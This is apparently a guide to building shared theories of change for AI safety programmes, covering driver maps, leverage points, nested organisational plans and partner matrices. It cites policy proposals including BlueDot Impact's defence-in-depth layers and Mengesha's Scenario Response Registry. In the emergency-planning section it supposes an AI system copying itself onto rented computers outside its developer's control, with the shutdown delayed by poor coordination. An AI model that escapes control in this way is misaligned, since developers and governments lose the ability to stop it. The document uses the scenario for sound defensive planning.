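| 6. Plan the change | A sketch of short-, medium- and long-term results | Sketched, without commitments from the organisations it mentions |
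| 7. Foster the transition | Three phases, from pilot projects to wide adoption | Proposed |

The biggest gap is the second step, because the later ones depend on it. For example, step 3 lists better coordination between technical and governance work as a lever. That may well be right, but the author would need to ask people on both sides what prevents them from coordinating.

One of the two example chains in step 3 is also incomplete. The author presents both as feedback loops, meaning closed chains of causes in which a change eventually strengthens or weakens itself. In the first, good research attracts funding, which pays for more research. In the second, media coverage raises public concern, which leads to hasty policy, which reduces useful safety work. The second chain doesn't lead back to media coverage, so it isn't yet a loop. To close it, the author would have to say whether less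 safety work leads to more coverage, perhaps through more accidents, or to less.

The SyDFAIS proposal calls its examples illustrative, lists the lack of clear measures of success as a weakness, and reports finding no analysis of how systemic design performs across different cases. There is no sign that BlueDot Impact adopted the proposal. When BlueDot explained its new plans in 2025, it described more than 50 interviews with experts and did not mention SyDFAIS.

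### Layers of defence

BlueDot Impact had been trying to write a plan for the AI safety field. In *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, working notes from December 2024, its staff listed eight ways to begin and rated six of them. One was to take each risk, write out the steps that lead to harm, and look for an intervention at each step. For a bioterrorist attack, the steps would run from a radicalised person getting help from an AI system, through making and releasing the weapon, to a pandemic.

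Staff rated only this method as easy to start, but they doubted that it would bring them close to a strategy by the end of the month. They expected three other methods to produce a plan sufficient for the problem, but rated all three as hard to start. They wrote, "We don't know where or how best to start actually building our plan."

By 2025 BlueDot Impact had settled on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that others remain when one fails. It proposed five:

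- preventing the training of dangerous models, for example through treaties or control of computing power
- detecting dangerous capabilities through tests and audits
- constraining what AI systems can do
- withstanding attacks, for example with better cybersecurity
- adapting society to advanced AI.

BlueDot lists the specialists that each layer needs, such as treaty negotiators for the first and crisis responders for the fourth. It does not say which organisations should employ them or what the people in one layer must give to those in another.

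This omission matters because some of the layers work only if others do too. A test that finds a dangerous capability doesn't prevent harm until somebody restricts the system. If detecting the capability and restricting the system each had an independent 0.6 chance of success, the probability of stopping the harm would be 0.36, compared with 0.84 if either step were enough on its own.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, also describes a layered approach, in which developers combine several safeguards and society prepares for their failure, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure. The report informs policymakers but does not recommend particular policies, so governments still have to decide who should build each layer.

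BlueDot Impact has already replaced this framework in at least one course. An earlier syllabus for *AGI Strategy* had a unit called "Defence in Depth". A later version, which covers the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, has a unit called "Strategies for the AGI Transition" instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Organisations that share a diagram would need someone to update it as courses change like this.

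### Planning for when prevention fails

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the clearest division of work between sectors. In frontier AI safety policies, developers say what test results would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a system. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and that nobody has worked out how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

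Suppose an AI system copies itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut the computers down. The cloud company plans to wait for a government order, and the government agency plans to wait for the developer's assessment of the danger. Although each plan is sensible on its own, together they may delay the shutdown by days. The three organisations could discover this problem in advance by reading one another's plans.

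Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan covering what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing resources, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

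Mengesha sets out what each type of organisation should do, but he doesn't name an authority, a country or a starting date, and he leaves how to begin for later work. Some roles are also unclear. He lists civil society as a relevant actor but not among those who would file plans, and he gives the task of choosing scenarios to the public authority in one place and to an independent panel in another.

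The evidence for the registry is indirect. Mengesha points to similar arrangements, such as the international rules that require countries to report health emergencies within a fixed time. He also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. Organisations could use a registry to see what others intend to do, but not to find out how much safety is enough, so it would address only part of the problem in the experiments.

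Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file plans they cannot carry out, and that these filings could create false confidence. His minimum version includes a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. The exercises seem essential, because a cloud company that has never practised shutting down a customer's computers may not know whether it can do so in an hour.

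### The nearest things to a shared theory

*AI Action Plan* (2024) proposes stages of action for the US government, its allies and industry. The government would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build basic oversight. It would then create a new regulator and a full legal regime, and finally extend that regime to other countries. Unlike the maps of the field, this plan explains how each stage makes the next possible. It is still a proposal to the actors it describes, and a shared theory of change would need their agreement.

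Other documents record agreement on part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers research on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and building them to be trustworthy. Partners could use it to decide what researchers should produce, but they would still need to work out who will use the results and why. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) announces "a remarkably broad coalition" against a race to replace people with machines. As Connell and Kubisch found with community programmes, a broad aim is easier to agree on than the rest of a plan.

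People in the field seem to feel that they lack a common plan. *Have we already lost* (2026) describes "the plan" for AI safety in 2024 only as its author understood it. A newcomer asked roughly 30 people working on AI what the overall plan was and found no consensus. Many of them did not think of their own work as part of an overall plan.

Cost is one likely reason that nobody has written a shared theory. Everyone would benefit from it, but whoever convened the partners would pay for most of the work, the same problem that Mengesha sees in preparing for emergencies. Some organisations also want incompatible things. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, while defensive acceleration may require developers to continue it, so their supporters probably cannot share one theory of change for the whole of AI safety. They might still share one for a narrower problem. For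 example, a campaigner for a pause and a developer who opposes one could both want companies to report serious accidents.

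## Mapping the drivers and drawing the shared diagram

Partners who want to share a theory of change first have to agree on what causes their problem. A driver map helps them do so. It is a diagram of the factors that cause or sustain the problem (the drivers), with arrows for the causal links between them. The partners look for drivers that somebody can change, then redraw that part of the map as a theory of change.

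The steps below follow the usual order, but most groups return to an earlier step at least once, for example when someone points out a cause everyone else had forgotten.

### Stating the problem and choosing whom to ask

Partners should write the problem as one sentence about something that can get better or worse, such as "Evaluators miss dangerous faults in AI systems before release." The cause could then be a lack of testers, late access to the systems, or something nobody has thought of yet. "We need more testers" is a poor choice because it already assumes a solution.

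They also need to set a boundary by deciding which AI systems, which countries and how many years the map will cover. A factor outside the boundary can still appear on the map as an influence, but the partners don't map its causes. For example, the map might include a national shortage of engineers but not the school curriculum behind it. In their handbook *Systems Mapping* (2022), Barbrook-Johnson and Penn consider setting the boundary one of the most difficult steps and warn that it can have a huge effect on the project. If the boundary leaves out developers' release schedules, the partners may conclude that missed faults are purely a training problem.

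Barbrook-Johnson and Penn recommend choosing participants who affect the problem and participants who suffer from it, some with daily experience and some with an overview. They also suggest including people who are usually overlooked, and perhaps someone to challenge the accepted account. For the missed faults, participants could include testers, their managers, the developers' engineers who receive the test reports, government officials, and someone who thinks testing before release is a waste of time. Each session works best with a small but mixed group. In their guide *How to design a Participatory Systems Mapping process* (2022), Penn and Barbrook-Johnson add that people are more willing to take part if the process fits their interests.

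### Three ways to collect causes

Craven (2017) developed the System Effects method to study why households lack reliable access to food. Each respondent draws a personal map of causes, and a researcher combines the maps. Craven reports that respondents could not express the varied causes in spoken answers. He attributes this to the sentence structure of many Western languages, which encourages people to think in a straight line from cause to effect. When drawing, people can add as many arrows as they like.

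Power to Persuade's *The complexity of citizen experience* explains how the maps are combined. The researcher turns each map into a table with one row and one column for every factor, and enters a 1 wherever the respondent drew an arrow from the row's factor to the column's. Adding the tables gives each link a weight equal to the number of people who drew it. Suppose 26 of 40 testers draw an arrow from workload to errors, nine draw one from weak training to errors, and one draws an arrow from "developers cut off our access at weekends" to workload. These links have weights of 26, 9 and 1.

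The weights measure how many people see a link, not how strong it is. The tester who mentioned weekends may be the only one who works them. A researcher should read the rare links before deleting any.

In participatory systems mapping, participants build one map together, usually over several workshops. They start with the outcomes they care about, list everything that influences or results from those outcomes, and then draw the links. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn leave existing policies until last, because participants who start with a policy tend to repeat a familiar story about how it works. The maps often have 50 or 100 factors, sometimes with several hundred links.

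The main advantage of a workshop is that people have to explain their reasoning to one another. When a manager draws an arrow from weak training to errors, a tester can object that the errors come from rushing. According to Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, the most useful thing a facilitator can ask for is more explanation. But the most senior person can easily dominate, and employees may keep quiet in front of their boss.

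Group model building comes from system dynamics, a way of simulating how a system changes over time. A facilitator helps the group sketch how the problem has grown or shrunk and find the feedback loops (closed chains of causes) that could explain the change. The result is usually a causal loop diagram, which a modeller can turn into a simulation if there is enough data.

*Understanding food insecurity in England* (2025) combined a literature review with group model building workshops for 17 experts to produce four diagrams of how the causes of food insecurity interact with policies such as Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. The method suits questions like this one, where a policy's side effects may undermine it. But the modeller has a lot of control over which feedback loops appear, especially if the participants find loops hard to follow.

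| Method | Who draws the map | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Effects | Each respondent separately | Reaches many people, and nobody has to speak in front of a boss or a competitor | Respondents don't hear each other's reasons, and the combined map may match nobody's view |
| Participatory systems mapping | A mixed group | Participants question each other and feel that the map is theirs | A few people can dominate, and outsiders find the map hard to follow |
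| Group model building | A group led by a facilitator or modeller | Shows how loops could drive change over time, and can lead to a simulation | Depends heavily on the modeller, and a simulation needs data and skill |

An AI safety programme could reasonably use two of these. Testers and developers' staff may not want to describe their employers' failings in a joint meeting, so they could first draw individual maps anonymously. A mixed workshop could then discuss the combined map and decide what to keep. Group model building is worth adding if the partners disagree about how the problem will develop, such as whether a delay in testing will correct itself or get worse.

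### Turning a list of causes into a map

The partners now have a long list with many duplicates. "Unfilled posts" and "not enough testers" probably mean the same thing, but "people keep resigning" is a cause of both. One way to tell whether two drivers are separate is to ask whether the first could rise while the second stayed the same. Software can suggest which phrases to merge. *The Participatory Systems Mapping Toolkit*, from CECAN, a British research centre that studies how to evaluate complex policies, includes guidance on using large language models in systems mapping. Somebody should still show the merged list to the people who wrote the original phrases.

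Each driver's name should describe something that can increase or decrease. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn against labels such as "technology", which cover too many things. In AI safety, "culture" is also too broad. One participant may use it to mean that managers ignore warnings and another that staff admire risk-taking, and these problems have different causes.

The next step is to draw arrows from cause to effect and give each one a sign. A positive sign means that the two drivers move in the same direction (more errors lead to more rework, and fewer errors to less), and a negative sign means that they move in opposite directions (more training leads to fewer errors). Participants often take "positive" to mean "good" and "negative" to mean "bad", which leads to wrong signs throughout the map. The facilitator can catch these mistakes by reading each arrow back as a question, such as "When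 workload goes up, do errors go up?"

Sometimes a link seems to be both positive and negative. A higher price brings in more money from each sale but may reduce the number of sales, so its effect on revenue is unclear. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn suggest adding "sales" as a separate factor, which gives each arrow a clear sign. If the partners still can't agree, they can mark the link as uncertain and record both views.

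Finally, the partners check the map with the participants, including anyone who answered alone. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn expect several rounds of checking. It helps to ask each person to find the part they know best and say what is wrong with it. The partners should also record what supports each link, such as a study, the team's own records or only a participant's experience, because they may not remember six months later.

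### An example with five drivers

Suppose a team that tests AI systems finds five drivers of its errors. A staff shortage raises the workload of the remaining testers, and a higher workload leads to more errors. Errors create rework, which adds to the workload. Weak training also leads to more errors. All five links are positive, and counting the arrows gives this:

| Driver | Links in | Links out | Total |
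|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Workload | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Errors | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rework | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak training | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Planners can find a loop by following the arrows from a driver until they return to it. Workload leads to errors, errors to rework, and rework back to workload. This loop is reinforcing, so a change in any part of it leads to further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number of negative links is balancing and tends to resist change. Staff shortage and weak training both affect the workload loop but are not part of it. If overworked testers started to resign, the map would need another arrow from workload to staff shortage, which would create a second reinforcing loop.

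The best place to act may be a driver with only one link, even though workload and errors have the most. A manager can't just order the team to make fewer errors, so she has to change something that causes them.

To see why, suppose each error takes ten hours to fix, and every 20 hours of extra work cause one more error a week. In Team A, the staff shortage adds 20 hours of work a week and weak training causes three errors a week. In Team B, the shortage adds 60 hours and weak training causes one error. Both teams settle at eight errors a week. In Team A, for example, fixing eight errors takes 80 hours. Adding the 20 hours from the shortage makes 100 extra hours, which cause five errors, and weak training causes the other three.

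| Change | Errors a week, Team A | Errors a week, Team B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Fill the vacancies | 6 | 2 |
| Fix the training | 2 | 6 |
| Halve the time each error takes to put right | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The two teams have the same map, the same link counts and the same number of errors, but Team A should fix its training and Team B should hire. A real team could find out which one it resembles by going through a month's errors and checking whether the tester didn't know what to do or was in a hurry. This would take a few days, and the manager would learn more from it than from any further study of the diagram.

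Link counts also depend on how finely people draw the map. Suppose a participant splits "errors" into "missed faults" and "false alarms". Workload and weak training each lead to both, and both lead to rework. Workload now has four links, more than any other driver, although nothing about the team has changed. Link counts can help identify drivers that deserve a closer look, but they are a bad reason to spend money on those drivers.

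### Meadows's leverage points

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change can have a large effect on the whole. Donella Meadows, an American systems scientist, published a well-known ranking of twelve in 1999. The list below runs from weakest to strongest, with examples from the testing team.

| Rank | Where to intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as budgets and quotas | Pay for two more testers |
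| 11 | Reserves that absorb shocks | Keep spare testers for busy weeks |
| 10 | Physical structure | Rebuild the computing system that runs the tests |
| 9 | Delays | Find errors within a day instead of a month |
| 8 | Balancing loops | Refuse new tests when overtime gets too high |
| 7 | Reinforcing loops | Stop errors from creating so much rework |
| 6 | Flows of information | Show testers which faults they missed |
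| 5 | Rules | Require a minimum time for every test |
| 4 | The power to change the system's structure | Let the team redesign its own procedures |
| 3 | Goals | Reward finding faults instead of meeting deadlines |
| 2 | The beliefs behind the system | Stop treating tests as a formality |
| 1 | The ability to question any set of beliefs | Accept that even the new view of testing may be wrong |

Meadows thought that people spend most of their effort on numbers, which rarely change how a system behaves. Her ranking is useful for widening a discussion stuck on budgets, though she herself called the order tentative and allowed for exceptions to every item.

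Team B is an exception. Hiring testers changes a number, which is the lowest-ranked kind of change, but it brings errors down to two a week. Breaking the reinforcing loop completely, so that errors create no rework, would leave four. If each error took 16 hours to fix instead of ten, Team B would make 20 errors a week. Hiring would then leave five, and breaking the loop would still leave four. The loop becomes the better target once an error takes more than 15 hours to fix, a threshold that can't be worked out from the arrows alone.

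Testing the ranking in the real world is much harder. A researcher would have to compare a change in a rule with a change in a budget, and nobody knows what size of rule change is equivalent to a £100,000 change in budget. Changes in goals and beliefs also take years and happen alongside many other changes. It can even be hard to decide which rank an intervention belongs to, since a new legal limit on working hours is both a rule and a number.

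*Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* (2026) reports that researchers usually identify and test leverage points with simulations, and it finds no transparent way to identify them from a large causal loop diagram alone. It proposes scoring each driver by its position in the network to produce a list of candidates. *Leverage analysis* uses similar measures from the study of social networks. Strelkovskii, Rovenskaya and Borghi (2024) argue for these measures in *Enhancing causal loop diagram analysis through network measures*, using maps of maternal and child health care in Tanzania and Zambia.

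These measures can save time on a map with 100 drivers, but they share the faults of simple link counts. One common measure counts how often a driver lies on the shortest route between two others. But effects also spread along longer routes, and in the testing team the effect of better training keeps going round the loop. The usual versions also ignore signs, so they can give a high score to a driver that helps one outcome and harms another. Planners can reasonably use the scores to choose which drivers to investigate first, then look for evidence about them.

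### Marking who can change what

A driver is a lever only if somebody can change it on purpose. For each promising driver, the partners should write down who could change it, by how much, and what they would have to spend or give up to do so. BEAM Exchange, a network for people who try to reduce poverty by changing markets, requires every action on its maps to belong to real people, firms or government departments, and every actor shown to have an action that matters. This rule stops partners from writing that "society" will do something.

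On the testing team's map, a manager can improve training, and a funder can pay for new staff. The developer decides when testers get access to a system, so it controls part of their workload. If access comes two weeks late, the testers have to do the same work in less time, however well trained they are. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn call an influential driver a possible lever if the people concerned can control it, and a possible vulnerability if an outsider does. The developer's timetable is therefore a vulnerability until the developer joins the programme.

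Participants may be wrong about their own power. A government official may say she can require early access, but her department's lawyers may disagree. A facilitator can ask each person to describe the last time they changed the driver they claim to control.

### From the map to a theory of change

A map of the whole problem contains far more than a plan needs. *Building a system-based Theory of Change using Participatory Systems Mapping* (Wilkinson, Hills and colleagues, 2021) describes how to develop a plan from such a map. The method is meant to address the fact that theories of change are often too simple and linear, and that system maps are often too complicated to act on. It keeps the feedback loops, wider context and possible bad effects that a planner might otherwise leave out.

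For example, CECAN and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) mapped British energy policy to understand how different policies interact. CECAN's *Negotiating complexity in evaluation planning at BEIS* explains that the government had a large number of policies affecting three goals that can conflict: lower emissions, affordable prices and a secure supply. To analyse such maps, CECAN combines network measures with participants' views about which factors are important, changeable and controllable.

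To turn the map into a plan, planners first select the relevant part of it. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, who published the 2021 method with two co-authors, describe several ways to do this in their handbook. Planners can keep every path between an intervention and the outcome they want, which shows what the intervention depends on. They can also follow the arrows forward from the intervention to look for side effects, or backwards from the outcome to see what else influences it. A planner who keeps only the paths that lead to the desired outcome will miss the side effects, so it is best to combine these approaches.

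Suppose the partners in the testing example choose training, staffing and access as their levers. They rewrite each driver as an outcome, not an activity, so "weak training" becomes "testers can run the main tests without help" instead of "run a training course". The partners then arrange the outcomes by time and by level:

| Level | First year | Second and third years |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Testers can run the main tests without help, and the vacancies are gone. | Reports contain fewer errors, and testers spend less time on rework. |
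| Evaluator and developer | Developers give testers access by an agreed date. | Developers get reliable results early enough to act on them. |
| The whole system | Evaluators and developers use the same definition of a dangerous fault. | Evaluators miss fewer dangerous faults before release. |

The last outcome is the reverse of the original problem. Working backwards from it helps to find gaps. Public Health Wales' *Applied Systems Thinking Approach Tools and Methods Guide* (2024) places this exercise between looking for leverage points and writing the theory of change. Nothing in the table yet explains why developers would agree to an access date, so the partners need to add an earlier outcome, such as a contract that includes the date or a law that requires it.

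The partners then draw arrows between the outcomes and label each arrow with its assumptions. "Testers spend less time on rework" should lead to "workload is manageable", but only if managers leave some of the saved hours free instead of accepting more tests. "Testers can run the main tests" leads to "reports contain fewer errors" only if the trained testers stay. The assumptions are more useful on the arrows than in a list at the end of the document because readers can see which step fails if one is false.

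Barbrook-Johnson and Penn also recommend asking how the plan could have no effect, or a bad one. In this example, developers who get test reports sooner might shorten the time they allow for testing, and the errors would come back. The partners should draw that possibility on the diagram.

A group can do all of this fairly quickly if the problem is narrow. *Supercharging Our Theory of Change for Equitable Health and Well-Being Globally* describes how 20 people revised their organisation's theory of change on social work and health. They read a briefing on the main issues and answered one question about what they could do. The organisers grouped the answers by theme, drafted causal maps and charts of change over time, and worked towards a final theory through storytelling and several revisions. The description doesn't report whether the organisation made better decisions afterwards.

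### How maps go wrong

Some maps become unreadable. Practitioners call very dense maps "horrendograms", and the British government's 2007 obesity map is a famous example. One test is to ask a partner who missed the workshops to trace a path from one action to one result. If she can't do it in a couple of minutes, the map isn't ready to share. The partners can keep the full version as a working file and give each audience only the part it needs. For causal loop diagrams, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn suggest spending half of a project's resources on design and communication. That large share is reasonable because many maps are never looked at again.

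A more serious mistake is to treat participants' opinions as evidence. For example, a report might claim that "the mapping found" that weak training causes errors, when participants only said they believed it does. Forty people can share a mistaken belief, particularly if they all work in the same field and read the same things. Planners who recorded what supports each link can see which of their main arrows rest on opinion alone, and investigate those before spending much. CECAN's (2020) report on the energy map has a separate section on uncertainty and evidence gaps, which is a good practice to copy.

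Restricting the map to links with published evidence would also be a mistake. Researchers study some parts of a problem much more than others, so the map would leave out whatever is hard to measure. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn defend using participants' knowledge for this reason. An arrow based on a tester's experience belongs on the map as long as everyone can see what it is based on.

Opponents are easy to leave out because they are less likely to accept an invitation and less pleasant to have in the room. Very quick agreement is a sign that they are missing, as is a diagram in which most of the harmful drivers are attributed to people who aren't there. For example, a map of missed faults drawn without developers may leave out what a delayed release costs them. The partners will then assume that developers delay releases once they know about a fault, and the plan will fail at that step. If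 opponents won't attend a joint workshop, the partners can interview them or hold a separate session, and keep both versions of the disputed links in the diagram.

Feedback loops often disappear when planners arrange outcomes in columns. The table above has this problem, since time runs from left to right and there is no obvious place for an arrow going back. Team A's diagram would run from better training to fewer errors, then to less rework and a lower workload, and stop there. Planners using it would expect better training to remove the three errors a week that weak training causes, leaving five. But a lower workload prevents further errors. If each trip round the loop takes a month, errors fall from eight to five in the first month, to 3.5 in the second and to about 2.8 in the third, and eventually settle at two. A funder who expected five and looked after a month would conclude that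 the training had had its full effect, when it had delivered only half. To avoid this, the partners can list the loops on the map before rearranging it and check that each one is still in the finished diagram, even if that requires an awkward arrow from the last column back to the first.

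## Fitting each organisation's plan inside the shared one

Each partner in a shared diagram still has its own staff, budget and board, and needs a plan that its staff and board can follow. This plan, its nested theory of change, feeds into the shared one. Partners can compare their nested theories before they have spent much money, to find outcomes that nobody is working on.

### Writing a nested theory

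Suppose a company that tests AI systems joins a programme to reduce the number of dangerous faults that evaluators miss. It could write its nested theory in five steps.

1. Choose the shared outcomes it can affect. The company picks "reports contain fewer errors" and "developers get reliable results early enough to act on them". It leaves out a common definition of a dangerous fault, because it is too small to set one.
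2. Separate what it controls, what it can influence and what it only hopes for.
3. Draw its own chain up to the chosen outcomes. The company will hire two testers and train the whole team, so that testers make fewer mistakes, spend less time on rework and finish their reports sooner.
4. Name what it needs from others. It needs access to each system four weeks before release, an engineer who can answer questions, and somebody else's definition of a dangerous fault.
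5. State what it will not do. It will not lobby for a law on access, because developers are its customers.

The chain should end with the shared outcome, in the same words the shared theory uses. If the company writes "developers value our reports" instead, its partners can't tell whether it has reached that outcome, because a developer may value a report that arrived too late to use.

For the second step, the company can ask whose decision each result depends on.

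| | Whose decision it depends on | Example | What a funder can fairly ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The company's own staff | Testers can run the main tests without help | Proof that it happened |
| Influence | People the company deals with | A developer delays a release after reading a report | A record of what the developer did and how the company followed it up |
| Interest | Mostly people the company never meets | Fewer dangerous systems are in use | A reasoned case that the company contributed |

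The company should not promise a result from the bottom row. If it does, it will probably either fail or take credit for other people's work. However, an agreement can sometimes give it more power. A contract with a fixed access date gives the company a date it can enforce, even though it still doesn't control the developer's timetable.

Each need in the fourth step marks a hand-off, where one organisation needs another's result. The company should write down what it needs, from whom, by what date, and what it will do if the result doesn't arrive by then. The developer then has to confirm the entry or cross it out, because the company can't count on a result the developer hasn't agreed to deliver.

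The fifth step matters because somebody else may have to do what the company won't. *Theory of Change for Organisations* (Kellett, 2017), a paper for the British charity network Bond, advises organisations to decide whom they can partner with, influence or support, and whom not to work with. It also suggests settling non-negotiables, such as an organisation's values or how it raises money, before the work begins. Partners in a shared programme should tell one another what theirs are. If the company will not risk its income from developers, its partners need to know before they rely on it to criticise a developer in public.

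One objection is that an organisation can complete all five steps without changing anything it does. Kellett found that some organisations write a strategy first and fit a theory of change to it afterwards. She thinks the theory can still help them explain and monitor their work if the strategy is fixed. But in a shared programme, every partner has a reason to show that the plan requires its current projects, so a funder could pay for a diagram that only describes what the partners were already doing.

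One way to check is to ask each organisation what it will start, stop or do differently, and how much money or staff time it will move. An organisation can sometimes rightly answer "nothing", because its existing work may already be what the programme needs. But if every partner gives that answer while the problem persists, they have probably just relabelled their work. This is less likely if each organisation follows Kellett's order of work, first describing how change happens for the people concerned, without mentioning itself, and then asking what it could add.

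### From a report to a repair

Many plans jump from an output to a benefit, for example from "we sent the report" to "the system is safer". The models of the Canadian evaluator John Mayne include the steps between. In Mayne (2017), goods or services have to reach the intended people, who have to react to them. Those people then gain some capacity, change their behaviour and obtain a direct benefit, which eventually improves their lives. A test report, for example, can lead to a repair only if it reaches the team that decides on the release and that team takes it seriously.

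If a programme works with several groups, Mayne gives each group its own nested chain and uses an overview to show how the chains join. Engineers and government officials may read the same report, but they need different things from it before they will change what they do.

The evaluator Andrew Koleros has developed a similar method that starts with the actors. In *How to Design Better Programmes in Complex Systems*, Koleros (2018) asks whether the people whose behaviour has to change have the capability (knowledge and skill), opportunity (such as access and money) and motivation to change it. A farmer who has the skill and motivation to use a new technology still won't use it if she can't afford it.

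For a developer's release team, which has to delay a release in order to repair a fault, the answers might look like this:

| Condition | What the release team needs | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Engineers who can reproduce the fault and repair it | The testing company, by explaining in its report how to reproduce the fault |
| Opportunity | Time before the release, and a manager with the authority to postpone it | The developer's directors |
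| Motivation | A reason to accept the delay | A government or a large customer, by holding rival developers to the same rule |

The testing company can help only with the first row. If the release team already understands the fault but has no time or reason to fix it, a more detailed report will change very little. Filling in the table also shows whether the team is one actor. If the engineers want to repair the fault and the sales staff want to keep the launch date, they need separate tables.

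### Why one actor's theory is not enough

A nested theory can succeed at every step and still leave no lasting change. Koleros gives the example of a programme that trains local police. The officers may behave better for a while, but some will transfer elsewhere, and new recruits will arrive without the training. The change would last only if whoever sets the national police curriculum revised it and senior officers considered training when deciding on transfers. The programme therefore needs a theory for each of these groups as well as for the local police.

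In a chapter of *Theories of Change in Reality*, Koleros uses this method to plan a foundation's work on young women's employment. The foundation first maps how employers, training providers, government, community leaders and other relevant actors behave now. It then describes how they would behave if the problem no longer existed, and looks for grantees who could bring about that change in each actor.

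Each actor gets its own theory of change. In the theory for training providers, a grantee offers money and technical help. The providers improve their courses, make contacts in industry and learn to track whether graduates find jobs, so they can then teach skills that employers want. This assumes, among other things, that employers are interested in the contacts and that providers see some benefit in becoming more effective. A system-level theory explains how the changes in all the actors should together raise young women's employment. The foundation's leaders can read that one, while a grantee works mainly from the theory for the actor it supports.

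The example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence that foundations get better results this way. *Using Actor-Based Theories of Change to Conduct Robust Evaluation in Complex Settings* (Koleros and Mayne, 2019) describes a real use of the method, in which nested theories gave structure to an impact evaluation of police reform in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That supports using nested theories to organise an evaluation of a complicated programme. Finding out whether they also lead to better programmes would require a comparison with programmes planned in some other way.

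### A matrix of organisations and outcomes

Partners can compare their nested theories in a table with a row for each shared outcome and a column for each organisation. Here is one for an imaginary city programme that helps young people into steady work. P means the organisation has agreed to produce the outcome, and U means its own plan uses the outcome.

| Shared outcome | Training agency | Employers' group | City council | Bus company | Family charity |
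|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people qualify in trades with vacancies | P | U | | | |
| Employers forecast next year's vacancies | | P | | | |
| Buses reach the industrial estate before the early shift | U | U | | | |
| Young parents have child care during shifts | | U | P | | P |

In the third row, the training agency and the employers are both counting on an early bus, but nobody has agreed to run one. The bus company is listed as a partner, but its column is empty, so it has no part in the plan. Perhaps it runs new routes only when the council pays for them, in which case the partners should talk to the council.

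The employers' group will produce the forecast of vacancies, but no other organisation plans to use it, although the training agency obviously should. The reason may be timing. If the agency fixes its courses in June and the forecast comes out in October, the forecast is four months late for one year's courses and eight months old when the agency plans the next year's. Publishing it in May would solve that problem. If the agency still didn't want it, the employers' group could stop producing it.

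In the child care row, the council and the charity may be duplicating each other's work. Or they may be serving different neighbourhoods, or one may be a useful backup for the other. The partners should find out which is true before they cut either service.

A row with both a P and a U can still have a mismatch in quantity or timing. If the training agency produces 100 graduates a year and the employers have 60 vacancies, 40 graduates will have no job to go to. Partners should therefore add quantities and dates to the important cells. The last outcome in a theory doesn't need a U, because its users are the people the programme is meant to help.

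A matrix can also hide conflicts of interest. The employers and the training agency both support the first outcome, but the employers might want far more qualified applicants than vacancies, since that keeps wages down, while the agency may lose its funding if its graduates can't find work. In AI safety, a developer and a testing company could both support "reliable results" while the developer pays for the tests. The testing company may worry that finding many faults will lose it the next contract, and the matrix wouldn't show this.

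For each important hand-off, someone should therefore ask each side separately what it would lose if the hand-off worked and who pays for it. The partners may be able to change the terms, for instance by having an independent fund pay the testing company. If they can't, they should record the disagreement next to the outcome or remove the outcome from the shared theory. People won't always admit to a conflict, so someone should also check how each organisation earns its money.

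### Matching the partners to the problem

The matrix can cover only the organisations that somebody thought to include. In *Capturing Collaborative Challenges*, van Tulder and Keen (2018) discuss how to choose them, and argue that a partnership's design should match the complexity of its problem. They divide society into government, business and civil society, and ask how many of these are failing to do what the problem requires.

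| Where the problem comes from | Suggested partnership | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| One sector is failing at its own job | Organisations within that sector | Firms jointly developing products for poor customers |
| A sector needs to take on responsibilities beyond its core work | Two sectors | Water operators working with partners from another sector |
| All three must act, but each finds it too risky to go first | All three sectors | Climate coalitions |

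Van Tulder and Keen complain that many partnerships are "coalitions of the willing", which include whoever wants to collaborate, when the problem requires a "coalition of the needed". An organisation needed to solve the problem may also be part of its cause. Some successful partnerships in conflict regions left a corrupt government out at first, but recognised that they would have to include it later. Partners can plan for an absent organisation by giving it a column in their matrix and marking what they need from it.

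They also use the term "not-my-goals" for goals that organisations may support but don't want to be accountable for. The early bus is an example. Everyone at the meeting would support it, so it's easy to forget that nobody has promised to run it.

Van Tulder and Keen's more original advice is to begin with the causes of the problem and with who is missing from the partnership. They propose that partnerships that do this are more likely to change a system than those that begin by agreeing on a vision. This is one of eight propositions they offer for further research, so it is still untested, but it is plausible because a broad vision gives nobody a reason to invite an awkward partner.

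The scheme's three sectors are too broad for AI safety. Developers, insurers and commercial testing companies all count as business, so an agreement between a developer and the company that tests its systems would be a partnership within one sector, even though the testing company is supposed to check the developer. The number of sectors is also a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. Removing lead from petrol involved governments, oil companies and car makers, but the remedy was simple. An AI safety programme should use the scheme to look for missing partners, but judge the difficulty of the problem separately.

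### How many levels to write

Most programmes need only two levels, a shared theory and a nested theory for each organisation. A third level is worth writing only if somebody will use it to make a different decision. A large developer might need separate theories for its safety researchers and its policy staff, who work with different people, but a charity with six employees does not need a theory for each employee.

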